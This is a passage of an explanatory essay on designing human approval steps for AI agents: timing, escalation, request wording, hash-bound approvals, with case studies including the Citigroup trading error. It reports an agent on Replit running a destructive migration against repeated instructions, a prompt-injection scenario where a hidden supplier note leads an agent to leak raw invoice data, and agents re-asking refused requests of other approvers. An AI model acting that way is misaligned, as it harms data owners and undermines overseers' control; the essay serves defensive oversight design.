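Professional chess offers a rare measure of decision quality, because a computer can calculate how much each move weakens a player's position. When the COVID-19 pandemic stopped in-person tournaments, elite players competed online from home. Künn, Seel and Zegners (2022), in *Cognitive Performance in Remote Work*, compared the players' moves in the two settings. The players performed significantly worse online, though the gap shrank over time, which suggests that they adapted.

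This is better evidence than a comparison of people who prefer to work at home with people who don't, because it compares the same people's decisions in both settings. But players at home also looked at a screen instead of a board, had no opponent across the table and were living through a pandemic, any of which could have made their play worse. An office worker who takes a laptop home keeps the same screen and software, so the effect on an approver may well be smaller.

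Radiologists also work away from the hospital. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues studied scans read remotely and found that serious disagreements with the hospitals' final reports were rare, even for advanced scans at night, so skilled people with suitable equipment can make difficult judgements at a distance. But the study had no comparison group of radiologists reading the same scans inside the hospital, so it can't show whether distance made them worse. The remote report may also have influenced the hospital doctors when they wrote their own.

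Approvers' care may depend more on whose work is at risk than on where they are. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8% of practitioners said they take more care with agents' requests at work than on personal projects. A mistake at work can affect customers and colleagues, and employers often have rules about what an agent may do. A developer working from home who approves the shop's migration can still affect its customers, so this finding gives no reason to expect them to be careless just because they are at home.

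## Choosing whom to ask, when and on what device

A team that designs an approval step can't make its approvers less tired, but it can decide which requests reach them and when. A sensible order for those decisions is:

1. Decide which actions need a person at all.
2. Sort those actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could undo it.
3. Decide which settings are good enough for each class of action.
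4. For each request, choose whether to ask now, hold it, pass it to someone else or refuse it.
5. Decide what happens if nobody answers.

Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole. It combines the evidence on attention, hurry, tiredness and screens with some simple arithmetic.

### Which actions need a person

Asking a person about an action is worthwhile when the harm they would prevent outweighs the cost of asking:

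h × L × d > cost of asking

where h is the chance that the action is harmful, L is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, and d is the detection rate. The cost of asking includes the approver's time, the interruption, the delay, and any sound actions the approver refuses.

For example, the shop's agent may want to read a project file. If reading it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1,000 loss, and the developer would catch 80% of harmful requests, asking prevents 8 cents of expected harm, which isn't worth an interruption. If the catch rate is the same for a migration with a 2% chance of causing a $100,000 loss, asking prevents $1,600 of expected harm, which is worth an interruption. Teams will rarely know these numbers well, but even if the estimate of prevented harm is off by a factor of ten, the decision is the same in both cases.

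When actions are hard to judge, how often to ask depends more on the numbers used. Turan chose to count wrongly allowing a forbidden action as 50 times as bad as a needless request. On the 125 difficult actions, asking about almost everything worked best if the reviewer never made a mistake, but fewer requests worked better if the reviewer tired. A lower ratio would have favoured asking less often.

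According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent asks for confirmation before actions that could be hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal or other real-world commitment. Permission to visit a website is separate, so a user who quickly chooses to always allow a shop's site still gets a request before the agent pays for anything there.

Some actions don't need a human approver because they should always be refused. If the shop never wants an agent to delete its backups, a standing rule can block that equally reliably at any hour.

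### Rules that users write themselves

Users could write such rules in advance, at a quiet moment, so that fewer decisions depend on the setting in which a request arrives. Yan tested this idea in an experiment with a simulated day of agent actions. One group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

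People who wrote rules blocked 40% of the overreaching actions, while people who answered a request for every action blocked 60%. The adjusted gap was 20.1 percentage points, with a margin of error from 8.1 to 32.1. When an AI model screened the requests first, people blocked 54%, but their lead over the rule writers was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

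The rules blocked or allowed only 46 of the 245 overreaching actions this group faced. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "never" rules stopped 31 of the actions, and the "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants were asked about the other 199 and approved most of them.

| Who decided before the request | Overreaching requests that people approved |
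|---|---|
| Nobody: every action produced a request | 96 of 238 (40.3%) |
| An AI model allowed some actions | 142 of 308 (46.1%) |
| The user's own rules | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

The 66.8% approval rate doesn't prove that writing rules makes people more permissive when a request arrives. People in the other two groups received requests for all seven overreaching actions, while rule writers received a request only if they had chosen "ask" for that kind of action. Choosing "never" removed requests they would probably have refused, which raised the approval rate for the requests that remained.

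This selection doesn't explain the whole gap. Counting the actions that the rules decided automatically, 148 of the 245 overreaching actions (60%) went ahead, 20 points more than in the group that answered every request. This comparison includes everyone and rests mostly on random assignment, although Yan recruited some people for the rules group alone near the end. Among the people recruited before that, the adjusted gap was 25 points, but only 16 of them wrote rules. So the design with user-written rules probably protected people less, but we can't tell from the experiment which part of it was responsible.

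Both private-information actions overreached, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without stopping any legitimate action. But 23 of the 35 rule writers chose "ask", and 17 of those 23 then let the agent read private messages. The rule writers couldn't know which actions were coming, so it was reasonable to keep the choice open. However, "ask" only postpones the decision, and the approver may have to make it on a phone while waiting in line.

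Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to recipients the user has repeatedly approved but still asking about new ones. The shop could also base rules on the time of day, for example by refusing any deletion on the production database between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. unless the on-call developer has declared an emergency.

### Predicting what the user would answer

Software could instead learn from the user's past answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues tried this for personal data in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025). They asked 205 people in the United States what an imaginary assistant could share with tools such as a travel-booking service. People could answer "always" or "never", or say yes or no for that one time. An AI model then predicted each person's answers from their earlier answers, their background and the answers of similar people.

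The model was right 85.1% of the time, but always answering yes would have scored 69.3% on the same test. Without any earlier answers from the user, the model scored 66.9%. Answers from one to four tasks raised this to 77.7%. With all the available history, the model still granted 15.2% of the requests that users had refused. When it answered only if its confidence was high, it was right 94.4% of the time, but it answered just 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user.

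The test also excluded all one-time answers. People chose those when they wanted to decide again next time, so such answers are probably harder to predict than "always" and "never".

A model that perfectly predicted the user's answers would also copy the user's mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. Wu and colleagues measured whether the model matched the user but did not measure whether the user was right. If the shop's developer has been approving migrations without reading them, a model that predicts the developer's answers will approve those migrations too.

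Predictions may be more useful for spotting unusual answers. If the developer approves something at night that they normally refuse during the day, the program could hold the action and ask again in the morning.

### Matching the setting to the action

For this purpose, an action is reversible if someone has tested a way to undo it and can do so before the harm occurs. The shop can correct a wrong price in seconds, but customers may have bought at that price already. With that definition, the shop could sort its agent's actions like this:

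| Possible harm | Reversible? | Example | Setting that should be good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Yes | Changing a test file | No request, with a review afterwards |
| Small | No | Sending one customer a delivery update | A phone that shows the whole message |
| Large | Yes | Changing how the checkout calculates tax | Any device that shows the change and how to undo it, if the approver is fully awake and can stay to watch the result |
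| Large | No | Deleting the old address column | A computer, with time to open the script and check the backup |

These settings are based on judgement, because nobody has measured how many harmful requests approvers catch in each of them. The last row is strict because people tend to neglect facts that aren't on the main screen, and they think less clearly just after waking.

The information an approver can check matters more than the device they use. A developer whose phone shows the script and the result of last night's test restore may be better placed to judge the request than one at a desk who would have to look for both. A ban on phone approvals would prevent the first developer from approving it.

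A program can usually detect the device and the local time, and a work rota shows who is on duty, but none of this shows that the approver is about to walk into a meeting or has slept badly. A "can't check this now" button lets the approver say so without having to approve or refuse.

Changing the action is often easier than changing the setting. If the shop's agent asks for separate approvals to copy the addresses and to delete the old column, the developer can approve the copy on a phone with little risk. The shop can then run on the new table for a week before anyone has to consider the deletion.

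### A request at 3 a.m.

Suppose the agent didn't split the migration, and finishes preparing it at 3 a.m. Running it has a 2% chance of doing harm, which would cost $100,000. If the agent wakes the developer now, the developer has a 50% chance of catching a harmful migration, compared with 80% if the agent waits until morning. All these numbers are invented.

expected missed loss = h × L × (1 − d)

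At 3 a.m. this is 0.02 × $100,000 × 0.5 = $1,000. In the morning it is 0.02 × $100,000 × 0.2 = $400. Waiting is worthwhile if the delay costs less than $600 plus the cost of waking someone. If lost sleep and slower work the next day cost $200, the limit is $800, or about $133 an hour over the six hours until 9 a.m. Postponing a routine tidy-up costs the shop far less than that, so the agent should hold the request.

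The answer changes if the action is an urgent repair. Suppose a faulty job is damaging customer orders at a cost of $500 an hour, and the agent proposes a fix with the same chance of harm and possible loss.

| Choice | Missed loss | Cost of waking | Total if delay costs $10 an hour | Total if delay costs $500 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake the developer and accept an immediate answer | $1,000 | $200 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
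| Wake the developer but decide at 3:30 | $700 | $200 | $905 | $1,150 |
| Hold until 9 a.m. | $400 | $0 | $460 | $3,400 |
| Run it without asking | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

Holding is the best choice for the routine migration but the worst for the repair, worse even than running the repair without approval.

Assuming the developer's detection rate rises to 65% as the grogginess passes, waiting half an hour saves $300 in expected losses, so it is worthwhile only if the delay costs less than $600 an hour. The developer can use the time to check whether there is a working backup.

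The agent could also ask a colleague in another time zone who is already awake to review the repair. If that colleague would catch 70% of harmful repairs, the expected cost is $600, lower than for any choice in the table. If the colleague doesn't know the database and would catch only 30%, the expected cost is $1,400, and the shop would do better to wake the developer.

Sometimes the agent can easily stop the damage first. If the shop has already given it permission to pause a job that is corrupting orders, it can do that at 3 a.m. without waking anyone. The repair may then be able to wait until morning.

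A team that doesn't know its detection rates can still use the calculation. Here h × L is $2,000, so every 10 points of detection are worth $200. If the team thinks that being woken lowers its approvers' detection rate by 10 to 40 points, holding is worth $200 to $800, before adding the cost of waking anyone. The calculation leaves out false refusals, which may also be more common at night. It also gives too little weight to a loss that would close the shop, since the shop can't average that out over many requests.

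### Batches, rotas and second approvers

The simplest way to release held requests is in batches. If requests arrive evenly and the developer answers them every two hours, each waits an hour on average, but the developer is interrupted once instead of several times. Anthropic's testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command over a long run of prompts, and a large batch recreates such a run. Small batches with the riskiest request first should reduce that problem, whereas a button that approves the whole batch would make it worse. Batching also works badly when the agent's next steps depend on the answer, because the agent must either stop or build on work that the developer may reject.

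A rota shares the requests among several people. Under Turan's assumed formula with a capacity of 25, one person answering 50 requests would catch about 87% of the harmful ones if those are spread evenly, while two people answering 25 each would catch them all. Real people will gain less, since they miss many harmful requests even when fresh. A new approver also knows less about what the agent has been doing, so the person going off duty needs to pass on any doubts.

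Rotas also let requesters wait for a more lenient approver, as some police officers in Utah did with warrant applications. An agent that repeats a refused request once a different approver is on duty would have the same effect, even if no one intended it. The new request should therefore include any earlier refusal and the reason for it.

A second approver helps most when the two people make different mistakes. If each catches half of the harmful requests and their mistakes are unrelated, only a quarter get past both. In the 3 a.m. example, that cuts the expected missed loss from $1,000 to $500, which is still more than the $400 from asking one rested person in the morning. If the harm is in a script that neither opens, the second approver adds nothing. Two approvers also wrongly refuse more requests. If each refuses 3% of sound requests and either can stop the action, together they refuse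 up to 6%.

When two people must approve an action, each should decide without seeing the other's answer, because someone who knows a colleague has already approved may check less carefully. Requiring two separate approvals is easiest to justify for actions that are both very harmful and irreversible.

### When nobody answers

If the approver doesn't respond, an irreversible action shouldn't run. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that OpenAI's agent could ask for feedback and, in some cases, proceed without it. That may be acceptable for actions that do little harm and are easy to undo. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown, after which the action runs unless the user has cancelled it. The user could still undo it afterwards. The countdown should start only when the user opens the request, because someone who isn't looking at the screen won't know to cancel.

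Requests should also expire. By 9 a.m. the database may have changed, or another developer may have edited the script. When the developer approves the held migration, the program should check that the script and its target haven't changed since 3 a.m., and send a new request if they have. The expiry time should leave the approver enough time to review the request.

Urgent requests need an escalation rule that sets whom to ask next and after how long. For the repair, the shop might contact the on-call developer at 3:00, a second engineer at 3:10 and the head of engineering at 3:20. If each has an 80% chance of answering within ten minutes, and their failures to answer are unrelated, the chance that nobody answers is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But if the paging service is down, none of them will answer, so the shop should test it regularly.

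The rule should send the request straight to the second engineer if the developer says "can't check this now", but end the request if the developer refuses. If a refusal didn't end the request, the agent would keep asking until it reached someone tired enough to approve it.

### Products that require someone to watch

A product can also require the approver to be present while the agent works. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, Operator's watch mode required supervision on email and financial sites. Its successor, ChatGPT agent, kept the feature. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) lists active supervision for critical tasks such as sending email, along with confirmation requests for purchases and training to refuse bank transfers.

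OpenAI's security chief said that the agent in the company's web browser, Atlas, would pause if the user moved away from the tab with a sensitive site (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*). Willison, a software developer, tested this on GitHub and on an online bank. Both times, the agent carried on while Willison used another application. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* says that the pause applied to "specific sensitive sites", so it may not have covered these two. Either way, a user couldn't safely assume that the agent would pause.

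Even when it works, a check like this shows only that the right page is open. It detects when an approver has switched to another tab, but not when they are talking to a colleague with the page open. Willison compares it to a car requiring the driver to keep their hands on the wheel.

OpenAI has since retired both products. Its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gives 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas was scheduled to stop working, and its *ChatGPT agent* says the agent is no longer available. The replacement works on a remote computer and continues after the user closes their laptop or turns off their phone. It pauses when it needs a confirmation, and the user can take over the browser from a phone. Approvers therefore no longer have to watch the agent and instead receive its questions while doing something else.

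Requiring the approver to be present still makes sense for short, dangerous steps. When the shop deletes the old address column, the program could require the developer to start the deletion from a computer and confirm the number of affected rows before the change becomes permanent. This takes a few minutes, and the developer chooses when to do it. Requiring someone to watch an agent for hours would remove much of the reason for using one.

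### What EU law will require

The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to intervene in its operation or stop it. The Act also says they should be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

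These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. For high-risk systems inside other products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations.

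The stand-alone category includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be covered, but one that reorganises a shop's database probably wouldn't. Article 14 doesn't mention phones, night work or response times. An approver woken at 3 a.m. may have every power the Act requires and still be too drowsy to use them, so a company can't rely on the Act to choose the approver's setting.

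### The risk that people switch approval off

The most serious objection to holding requests is that people will tire of waiting and disable approval. A developer who finds that the agent sat idle from 3:05 a.m. until 9 may turn approval off before the next overnight run. Many Claude Code sessions already run with permission checks bypassed.

In the 3 a.m. example, holding a request lowers the expected missed loss from $1,000 to $400, but switching approval off raises it to $2,000. Counting only that request, holding still reduces the expected loss unless it leads more than 37.5% of users to switch approval off.

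But someone who switches approval off usually does so for daytime requests as well. Suppose each user gets nine such requests by day and one at night. Asking about all of them immediately has an expected missed loss of 9 × $400 + $1,000 = $4,600. Holding the night request changes that to $4,000 for a user who keeps approval on and $20,000 for one who turns it off. On these figures, holding the request increases the average loss if more than 3.75% of users turn approval off because of it.

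Nobody has measured how many people respond to held requests this way, but the calculation is a good reason to hold very few. If most routine actions run without a request, and the agent can do other work while it waits, a held request delays the developer little. The program can also show when it will ask again and let the developer answer sooner by opening the script. An impatient developer can then open the script, which is faster than turning approval off and keeps the check in place.

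Some products let a company block the setting that turns approval off. Developers under pressure may then write very broad "allow" rules or move the work to a tool the company doesn't control. A team that starts holding requests should therefore count new "allow" rules and sessions that bypass approval, both before and after the change. If these counts rise, the team should hold fewer requests, even if the remaining approvals look more careful.

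## Writing the approval request

A team often can't control when a request reaches the approver or what device they have with them, but it can control what the request contains. As the hotel experiment by Papismedov and Fink suggests, a request should put what the approver needs on its first screen:

- the exact action and what it acts on
- its effect
- anything unusual about it
- whether anyone can undo it, and at what cost
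- what happens if the approver refuses

### One request, two versions

A bad request for the shop's migration might look like this:

> Run `migrate 42 --db shop-prod`?
>
> Allow / Deny

It is accurate, and a developer who read the script an hour ago might need nothing more. Anyone else has to open the script or guess. Here is a better version:

> Copy customer addresses to a new table, then delete the old column?
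>
> Where: live shop database
>
> Effect: affects 48,200 customers; checkout closes for about three minutes
>
> Unusual: in a trial run, 212 addresses lost their second line
>
> Undo: only from the 2:00 a.m. backup, which would also erase orders placed since then
>
> If you refuse: the shop keeps working as it does now, and the agent waits for you
>
> Run migration / Fix the script first / Keep the old column / Can't check this now

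This version is about 80 words long and takes about 20 seconds to read. The developer can also see from it that the script doesn't copy the second line of an address, which is a good reason to refuse. With the short version, they would have to open the script and notice this themselves.

The plain question comes first because some people read little else. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 25.2% of respondents said they focus on the command or title of a request. The exact command should still be one tap away, since an expert may want to compare it with the description.

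The program that sends the request, rather than the agent, should supply the facts, because an agent that has misunderstood its own script will also describe it wrongly. The program can count the customers, run the script on a copy of the database and look up the time of the last backup. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that they had approved an action expecting the agent to do one thing, and it did another.

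The "unusual" line is the hardest to write automatically. A program can compare the action with a trial run, with past actions and with the task the user set. A mismatch with the task is especially useful to report, because 67.3% of the survey's respondents said they are less likely to allow a request that doesn't fit the task. If the checks find nothing unusual, the request should list what the program checked, such as "Trial run copied all 48,200 addresses in full", because "No problems found" could also mean that nothing was checked.

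"Can be undone: yes" would be misleading here, because restoring the backup would bring back the addresses but lose the morning's orders. The line about refusing matters because an approver who thinks that refusing might break the shop has a reason to say yes.

The approver also needs to choose what a refusal covers. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. "Fix the script first" lets the agent correct the script and ask again, while "Keep the old column" should stop it from deleting the column by any other route.

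Each button is labelled with its result, because a general label can mislead. In *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) describe doctors who clicked "cancel" to dismiss a drug warning but cancelled the prescription instead.

Much of this advice resembles existing guidance for clinical alerts. *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* (Marcilly, Ammenwerth and colleagues, 2018) condenses nine publications into 60 principles and matches 45 of them to known flaws in medication alerts. The principles include ranking alerts by severity and grouping minor ones in a single display. The evidence is one-sided, as the researchers acknowledge, because published evaluations mostly report what goes wrong when a system breaks a principle and rarely test whether following it improves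 decisions.

### The Citigroup sale of 2 May 2022

A trading error at Citigroup shows how badly a warning can fail. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, investigated the error, and each described it in a *Final Notice* (2024).

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. A tool for building the list of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the sale directly into the order system. The system accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. At about $7,700 a unit, this created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 stocks.

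The trader then checked the size of the sale in a field that normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader had expected to see 58 million and clicked "Execute". Other fields on the screen displayed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

At 8:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, only 18 of which were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings, which a trader can override. The most useful warning, meant to flag any group of orders worth more than $100 million in total, was at the bottom of the list and didn't give the total because of the missing price data.

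The window had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader overrode the warnings without scrolling through the list. The hard blocks cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion. A final confirmation window then showed the total value of the remaining 291 orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The orders went to an algorithm that was supposed to spread the sales over the day, which limited the damage.

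| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system didn't accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| They began to sell, then automatic controls suspended them | 242 | $163 billion |
| They kept selling until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

At 9:07 the trader opened a risk system to check a colleague's entry, expecting the desk to be $1.075 billion long, meaning it would gain if prices rose. Instead it was $800 million short, and the short position was growing quickly. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 9:10.

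By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares had fallen just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The firm lost $48 million, and the regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million, though the PRA's fine also covered wider failings over four years.

### What the display explains and what the holiday explains

Poor display probably contributed a great deal to the trader's decision. The field the trader relied on showed a false value that looked right, and the warning about the total was buried in a list. To read the whole list, the trader would have had to go through 40 screens of 18 lines. In the press release on its fine, the FCA likewise blames poor design for letting the trader override the warnings without reading them all.

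The trader may also have been used to dismissing the pop-up warning. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk had closed a similar one and missed a real fault in the orders. That trader said the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. The firm's internal auditors also reported that year that managers in the region didn't monitor whether traders' overrides were appropriate.

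The trader clicked "OK" even though the last window correctly showed $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale, so the display can't fully explain the error. The notices don include a reason, but the trader may have already confirmed the size mentally and treated the window as a formality. A line such as "You usually sell less than $100 million" might have helped more than the total alone, though nobody tested one.

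The holiday mainly affected the monitoring after the trader had approved the sale. At 8:48, eight minutes before the orders went out, the team that normally watched the firm's own orders handed over to a desk that usually watched clients' orders, because the team's staff were on leave. The covering desk didn't escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders and was busy answering clients asking why the market was falling. Its staff called other desks and read the news to find the cause, not realizing that it was their own firm.

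The monitoring team had been short of staff even before the holiday, with one job vacant for a year. A separate team was working that morning, but its system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale.

Better monitoring could have shortened the 14 minutes of selling, but it couldn't have prevented the trader's click. Neither notice describes the trader as tired, hurried or doing someone else's job, and neither attributes the missing index price to the holiday. The case is therefore poor evidence that people approve carelessly on holidays.

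A hard block on the total would have mattered more than either the display or the staffing. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. By the time of the incident, its limit was $4 billion, which would have cancelled the entire sale. The London business added the same limit 11 days after the incident. The shop can add a similar block to its migration. If the trial run shows that some addresses don't copy in full, the program can keep the old column even if the approver misses the warning.

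### Experiments with agent displays

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three Microsoft Research studies that tested whether better displays help people check an agent's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent used a web browser to complete tasks, and its normal display listed every step it took.

In the initial study, participants ran three tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find one, and only three of the participants noticed. Another participant accepted a shopping cart because the agent's log listed three added items, although the browser showed only two.

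The researchers then tried three ways of summarising finished tasks.

| Summary | What it showed | Judged wrong answers correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's steps in order | 39% | 427 seconds |
| Citation | A short explanation linked to evidence | 52% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | What the task required and what the agent had assumed | 65% | 542 seconds |

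Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable. The specification may have helped by directing their attention to the result instead. But each summary came with different tasks, and people spent longest on the specification, so its better score may not be due to the format.

The last study added a specification to the normal display. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, with links to the relevant screenshots. Every participant judged four finished tasks with the new display and four with the normal one. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

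| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed one, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small gain in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48. Based on the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, but they rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one.

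The study is small, and the 41-second saving could be chance. The rise in confidence is only slightly more certain, but it is worrying because it occurred when people were wrong. The ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, the display showed a green tick. This is another reason to get the facts in a request from the program instead of the agent.

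Hossain and colleagues tested requests using a separate record of the agent's actions. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so an approver can't detect the problem from that action alone.

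The best-performing version of the request quoted the user's original instruction and gave the exact file and recipient. It then stated the combined effect in one place: the file came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It didn't label this a violation, so the approver still had to judge whether it was one. They could check the statement by opening the records behind it.

| What the approver saw | Forbidden actions approved | Harmless actions refused | Questions about the action answered correctly |
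|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 57.1% |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 67.9% |
| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 12.5% | 76.7% |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 81.7% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the extra benefit of organising those facts is uncertain. People who saw more information also refused harmless actions slightly more often. This difference could be due to chance, but if it is real it matters, because most real requests are harmless. If 20 of 1,000 requests were harmful and these rates held, people shown the stated consequence instead of the short description would stop about 6 more harmful actions and refuse about 57 more harmless ones. Those extra refusals are worth accepting when the action is deleting customer data, but not when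 it is reading a file.

Stating the consequence didn't help when the problem depended on a chain of steps. People who saw both the full log and the stated consequence approved 7 of 30 such actions. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

A summary can also be wrong. Hossain and colleagues tested the software that traces consequences on 120 violations. It identified 107, missed 7 and reported that it lacked the evidence to decide on the other 6. The participants saw only correct summaries, so we don't know whether they would have caught a false one. They might well have trusted it, given how confident people became with the new display in the Microsoft study.

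The same software worked better when it could block actions by itself. In 120 runs with a hidden attack, one agent carried out a forbidden action in 52 runs without the block and in 6 with it. For another agent, the block reduced the number from 58 to 7. With the block, each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. These were small AI models in a controlled test with complete records, so the block may work less well elsewhere. But the result supports using hard blocks where a program can recognise a forbidden action, and asking a person about the cases it can't decide.

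### When extra effort helps

Designers sometimes add friction, or extra effort before a person can approve. Friction is useful if it makes the approver learn something about the action. For example, number matching makes an employee look at the login screen.

Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, which Nasuhara and colleagues studied, used an unusually strong form of friction. If a doctor prescribed two drugs that shouldn't be combined, the system blocked the order until the doctor contacted the hospital's pharmacists for a password. The doctor also had to choose a reason for the override from a list.

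After merging repeated alerts, the researchers counted 170 in one year. Doctors cancelled 59 of the prescriptions and overrode the other 111 alerts (65%). Nasuhara and colleagues argue that doctors must have been aware of the danger when they overrode an alert. That is plausible, but the system recorded only the passwords, so we don't know how often a pharmacist explained the risk. The list of reasons clearly achieved less, since doctors almost always chose "others".

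As with other alerts, the high override rate doesn't mean the password failed. The medical records showed no resulting incidents up to 28 months later, though with only 111 cases, the true rate of harm could be nearly 3%. The study also has no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of the 59 cancelled prescriptions doctors would have cancelled after an ordinary warning.

*How Regrouping Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry Layout Influences Physicians' Prescription* (Wipfli, Ehrler and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial in Geneva that made alerts less disruptive. In the trial, 22 doctors and medical students wrote prescriptions for invented patients. One layout showed alerts next to whatever had triggered them, and the other showed them together in a table at the bottom of the screen.

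| Average per scenario or participant | Alerts next to the trigger | Alerts in one table |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish a scenario | 146 seconds | 117 seconds |
| Time spent looking at alerts | 120 seconds | 71 seconds |
| Alerts opened | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| Alerts rejected | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 5.3 | 4.4 |

People worked faster with the table, but they opened fewer alerts and rejected more. They may have avoided needless interruptions or overlooked something important. The number of prescriptions they corrected didn't change significantly, but the researchers didn't check whether the prescriptions were medically sound. The researchers suggest that the table may encourage doctors to manage alerts more actively, but carelessness would explain the results just as well. People preferred the slower layout, so speed isn't a reliable guide to what users want.

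Neither study involved AI agents, but they suggest a practical test. If someone could complete the extra step without knowing what the action does, the step probably won't improve their decision. A five-second wait or a box for typing "CONFIRM" fails this test. Calling the colleague who looks after the database might pass it, because they may know that another program still uses the old column.

The FCA criticised Citigroup's system for not requiring traders to scroll through the warnings before overriding them. Scrolling might have made the trader pause, but someone can hold down a key for 39 more screens without reading them. Even a careful reader would have found the total missing from the final warning. Putting the correct total at the top would have been quicker than forced scrolling and probably safer.

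Friction should also be rare. An extra step that adds 20 seconds to each of 40 daily requests takes 13 minutes of the developer's day and becomes a habit. Using the step only for the deletion of the old column takes 20 seconds and gives the developer more reason to notice that this request is different.

### Tying approval to the exact action

A clear request protects the shop only if the program does what the request described. Suppose the developer approves migration 42 at 9:00, and the agent improves the script at 9:05. The command is still `migrate 42`, so a program that checks only the command's text would run a script that nobody has approved.

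Approving a goal is riskier still, because the agent can choose any action that seems to serve it. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on agent security, describes a July 2025 project by the software-business community SaaStr on the coding platform Replit. The user had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, but it ran a destructive migration on the live database and erased records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. Nobody had seen the exact migration before it ran, and no program enforced the instruction to change nothing.

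A program can tie an approval to one action with a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the script produces a different hash. For the shop's migration, the process would be:

1. The program saves the script and calculates its hash.
2. It sends the request, which describes that saved script and the database it will change.
3. If the developer approves, the program stores the hash together with the database's name, the developer's identity and an expiry time.
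4. Just before running the script, it calculates the hash again and checks that the important conditions still hold.
5. If everything matches, it runs the script once and marks the approval as used. Otherwise it stops and sends a new request.

Marking the approval as used prevents the agent from running the same deletion again next week. The hospital's password gave weaker protection because it changed once a day, not with every prescription, so a doctor could presumably have reused it for a different pair of drugs.

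The hash shows that the script hasn't changed, but the database may have. After the developer approved deleting the old address column, a new version of the checkout might have started saving delivery instructions there. The script would still match its hash, but running it would destroy those instructions.

Such changes become more likely the longer an approval waits. If they happen at random, the chance of at least one is

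chance of a change = 1 − e^(−r × t)

where r is the average number of relevant changes per hour and t is the number of hours between approval and action. With one relevant change a day on average, the chance is about 0.1% after two minutes but 22% after six hours. The same applies to time spent waiting for an answer if the request still shows old information, so the program should refresh a held request when the developer opens it.

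The program should check only the facts that would have affected the decision. For the deletion, these might be that the new table contains every address in full, that no other program still uses the old column, and that the latest backup is less than a day old. Customers place orders all the time, so a program that required the whole database to stay the same would reject every approval, and the developer would get used to approving the same request again.

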